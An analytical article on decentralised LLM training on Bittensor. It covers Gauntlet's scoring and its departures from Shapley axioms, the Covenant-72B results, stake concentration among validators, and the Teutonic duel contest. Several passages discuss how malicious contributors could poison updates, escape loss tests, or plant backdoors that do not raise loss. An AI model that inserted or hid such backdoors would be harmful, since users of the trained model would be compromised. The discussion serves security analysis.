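C ranks first under the Shapley value and last in Gauntlet's test. If that order persisted and all three passed the copying check equally well, C would have the lowest final score and earn nothing. Randomly assigning text makes such cases less likely, because honest contributions then overlap to a similar degree. Gauntlet would be much less suitable for a network whose members hold different private data.

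Testing each contribution alone violates the efficiency axiom, because the scores sum to 13 although the group's work is worth 8. Dividing a fixed payment in proportion to the scores corrects the total but not the individual shares. The raw loss score satisfies the symmetry, null-player and linearity axioms, but the later steps break all three. Linearity fails because rankings do not add up across utilities. The null-player axiom fails because the subtraction can result in payment to a participant that contributes nothing. Symmetry fails because two participants whose work has the same effect can earn different amounts if their histories differ.

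Gauntlet's validator measures loss only four times per participant, before and after the participant's change on each of two texts, or 20 times for five participants. Exact Shapley values for 20 contributors would require measuring 1,048,576 coalitions. If each measurement took ten seconds, Gauntlet's test would take just over three minutes and the exact calculation 121 days. Estimating the Shapley values from 65 random joining orders would still take 3.6 hours, while a round of the larger run lasted about 21 minutes.

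### The two training runs

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. The supplied program processed about 400,000 tokens (pieces of words) per participant per round, but participants could change it to process more. For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained the same kind of model conventionally, for the same number of steps, on 120 billion tokens. Both models scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and their scores on two other tests were within half a point of each other. The open run therefore matched conventional training per step, but it used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens, so it may have needed considerably more data.

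Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants didn't need approval, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which excludes most private individuals. The table compares the model's percentage scores with those of two models trained in conventional data centres and INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by approved participants.

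| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Strangers whose work was scored were therefore still able to train a model about as good as conventional ones of similar size, although those conventional models are old. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

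On average, 24.4 participants submitted pseudo-gradients in each round, and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. Gauntlet excluded about 31 per cent of submissions. Each round allowed up to 20 contributors, so the limit probably does not explain all the exclusions. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, low quality and suspected copying, but do not report how many submissions Gauntlet excluded for each reason or how many it excluded by mistake.

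At least 70 identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one party can hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

Both runs normalised contributions before averaging them. The first scaled every pseudo-gradient to the same length and used only the sign of each averaged entry to update the model. Covenant-72B instead scaled contributions relative to their median length. Suppose 19 pseudo-gradients have length 1 and a malicious one has length 100. The malicious one can move a plain average by 5, over five times as far as all the others together. Scaled to the median, it can move the average by only 0.05. This protection suits assigned data, because honest contributors' pseudo-gradients should then have similar lengths, and it requires most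 of the selected contributors to be honest.

Neither paper reports a test with deliberate attackers. The only simulated faults came from the participant that had fallen three rounds behind. In the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues write that normalisation greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants, but they give no figures. They also acknowledge that an attacker may escape detection, or do damage with a single contribution before its score falls.

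Testing only a random subset of participants each round makes such attacks easier. If 25 participants are active and the validator tests five per round, an attacker that has earned a place has an 11 per cent chance of going ten rounds without a loss test. The fast checks cover every selected contributor but do not measure harm. The penalties Lidin and colleagues describe are lower pay and removal from the average, so the deterrence condition fails for any attacker that gains more from an attack than it expects to lose in pay.

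The runs do provide evidence that open training can survive whatever cheating its participants tried. They provide none about backdoors.

### Who controls the scores

Bittensor spreads the scoring over several validators, which must lock up tokens, called their stake, as security. A procedure called Yuma Consensus combines their scores. For each participant, it finds the highest score that validators holding at least half of the stake matched or exceeded, and lowers any higher score to that level. It then adds up the scores, weighted by stake.

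This stops a minority from inflating a score but gives a validator with most of the stake a lot of power. Suppose validator X has 60 per cent of the stake. If X gives a participant 0.1 and all the others give 0.5, the others' scores are cut to 0.1. If X gives 0.5 and the others give 0.1, no score is cut and the stake-weighted average is 0.34. Validators also earn more when they agree with the stake-weighted majority, so a validator can profit by copying scores instead of running the tests.

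In the 2025 design, the model depended on a single validator, the one with the largest stake, which supplied the list of selected contributors and the saved copies of the model from which newcomers started. Lidin and colleagues chose this for simplicity and suggest decentralising it later. Until then, participants have to trust that validator to test honestly, to choose random text that nobody can predict, and not to favour its own identities. Because the text and the pseudo-gradients are public, others could repeat the tests and expose a false list, but somebody would have to pay for the computing. By contrast, the academic ledger-based designs, PoShapley-BCFL and SI-ChainFL, give several parties a say in which updates enter the model. Gauntlet also relies on a commercial cloud service to store and deliver every pseudo-gradient.

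The distribution of stake therefore matters. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined 121,567 wallets across all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. At the time, the participants doing the work, called miners, received 41 per cent of each subnet's rewards, validators and their backers received 41 per cent, and the subnet's owner received 18 per cent.

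In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake and received 24 per cent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could together control a majority of the stake. Counting miners exaggerates the concentration somewhat, since they do not vote on scores. Among validators alone, the top 1 per cent still held 66 per cent of the stake in the median subnet.

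Lui and Sun also found that rewards followed stake more closely than performance:

| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. This is convincing for validators, whose reward formula includes their own stake. It is less convincing for miners, because the formula they give for a miner's reward includes the validators' stake but not the miner's own. Miners' stakes and rewards may be correlated because miners who earn more also accumulate more tokens. Lui and Sun also measure performance by agreement among validators, which is not an independent measure of quality.

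One proposed limit would ignore any stake above the 88th percentile, raising the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20 per cent. A large holder could evade this limit by splitting its tokens among many wallets, as in other Sybil attacks.

Their data end just before a major change to how Bittensor divides rewards between subnets, so the figures may no longer hold. Under the newer rules, many subnets support the price of their own tokens by destroying the rewards meant for miners. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that 67 of 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 per cent of these rewards in April 2026. Miners on those subnets would receive almost nothing, however accurately their contributions were scored.

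### Covenant AI's departure and its replacement

On 9 April 2026, a month after publishing its largest model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of controlling the network and suspending rewards to Covenant's subnets. TAO lost 15 per cent of its value within two hours. Steeves's first public replies did not address the accusations.

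Gaspar, who discloses a financial interest in the attention Bittensor receives, writes that Steeves later dispelled many of them but does not specify which. Covenant also sold all its subnet tokens, which cut their prices by as much as 40 per cent. The two accounts agree that a group of three people could make changes to the network. A participant's pay therefore depended on those three people, the subnet's owner and the validators. In February, Steeves had presented a plan to fully decentralise governance by the end of 2026.

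Subnet 3 restarted without Gauntlet. The Bittensor community site TAO Daily reported that Steeves rebuilt it within four days under the name Teutonic, to train a model with one trillion parameters. Each participant now trains a complete model, starting from the current best one, and submits it as a challenger, instead of sending pseudo-gradients to be averaged. The evaluator measures both models' loss on the same passages and estimates a lower confidence bound on the average improvement. The challenger wins only if that bound exceeds a threshold, 0.0015 by default.

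The first contest ran from June to August 2026. *Teutonic-I 10B*, by dendriteholdings, reports 2,163 duels and 203 winners. The resulting model has only 8.6 billion parameters but averages 62.3 per cent on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6 per cent for Covenant-72B. Participants chose their own training data and did not have to disclose it, so the comparison cannot show which scoring method works better.

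A duel measures a winner's marginal contribution in the order the models arrived. If the test text stayed the same, the winners' improvements would add up to the total gain, as efficiency requires, but each winner's credit would depend on when its model arrived. An exact copy of the current best model gains nothing, so the contest needs no assigned data to catch copying. However, more than nine in ten duels produced no winner, and two good challengers cannot combine their work. A malicious winner is also more dangerous than a malicious participant in Covenant-72B, where each selected participant supplied about a seventeenth of one step. A Teutonic winner supplies every parameter of the model, including any backdoor that does not raise the loss.
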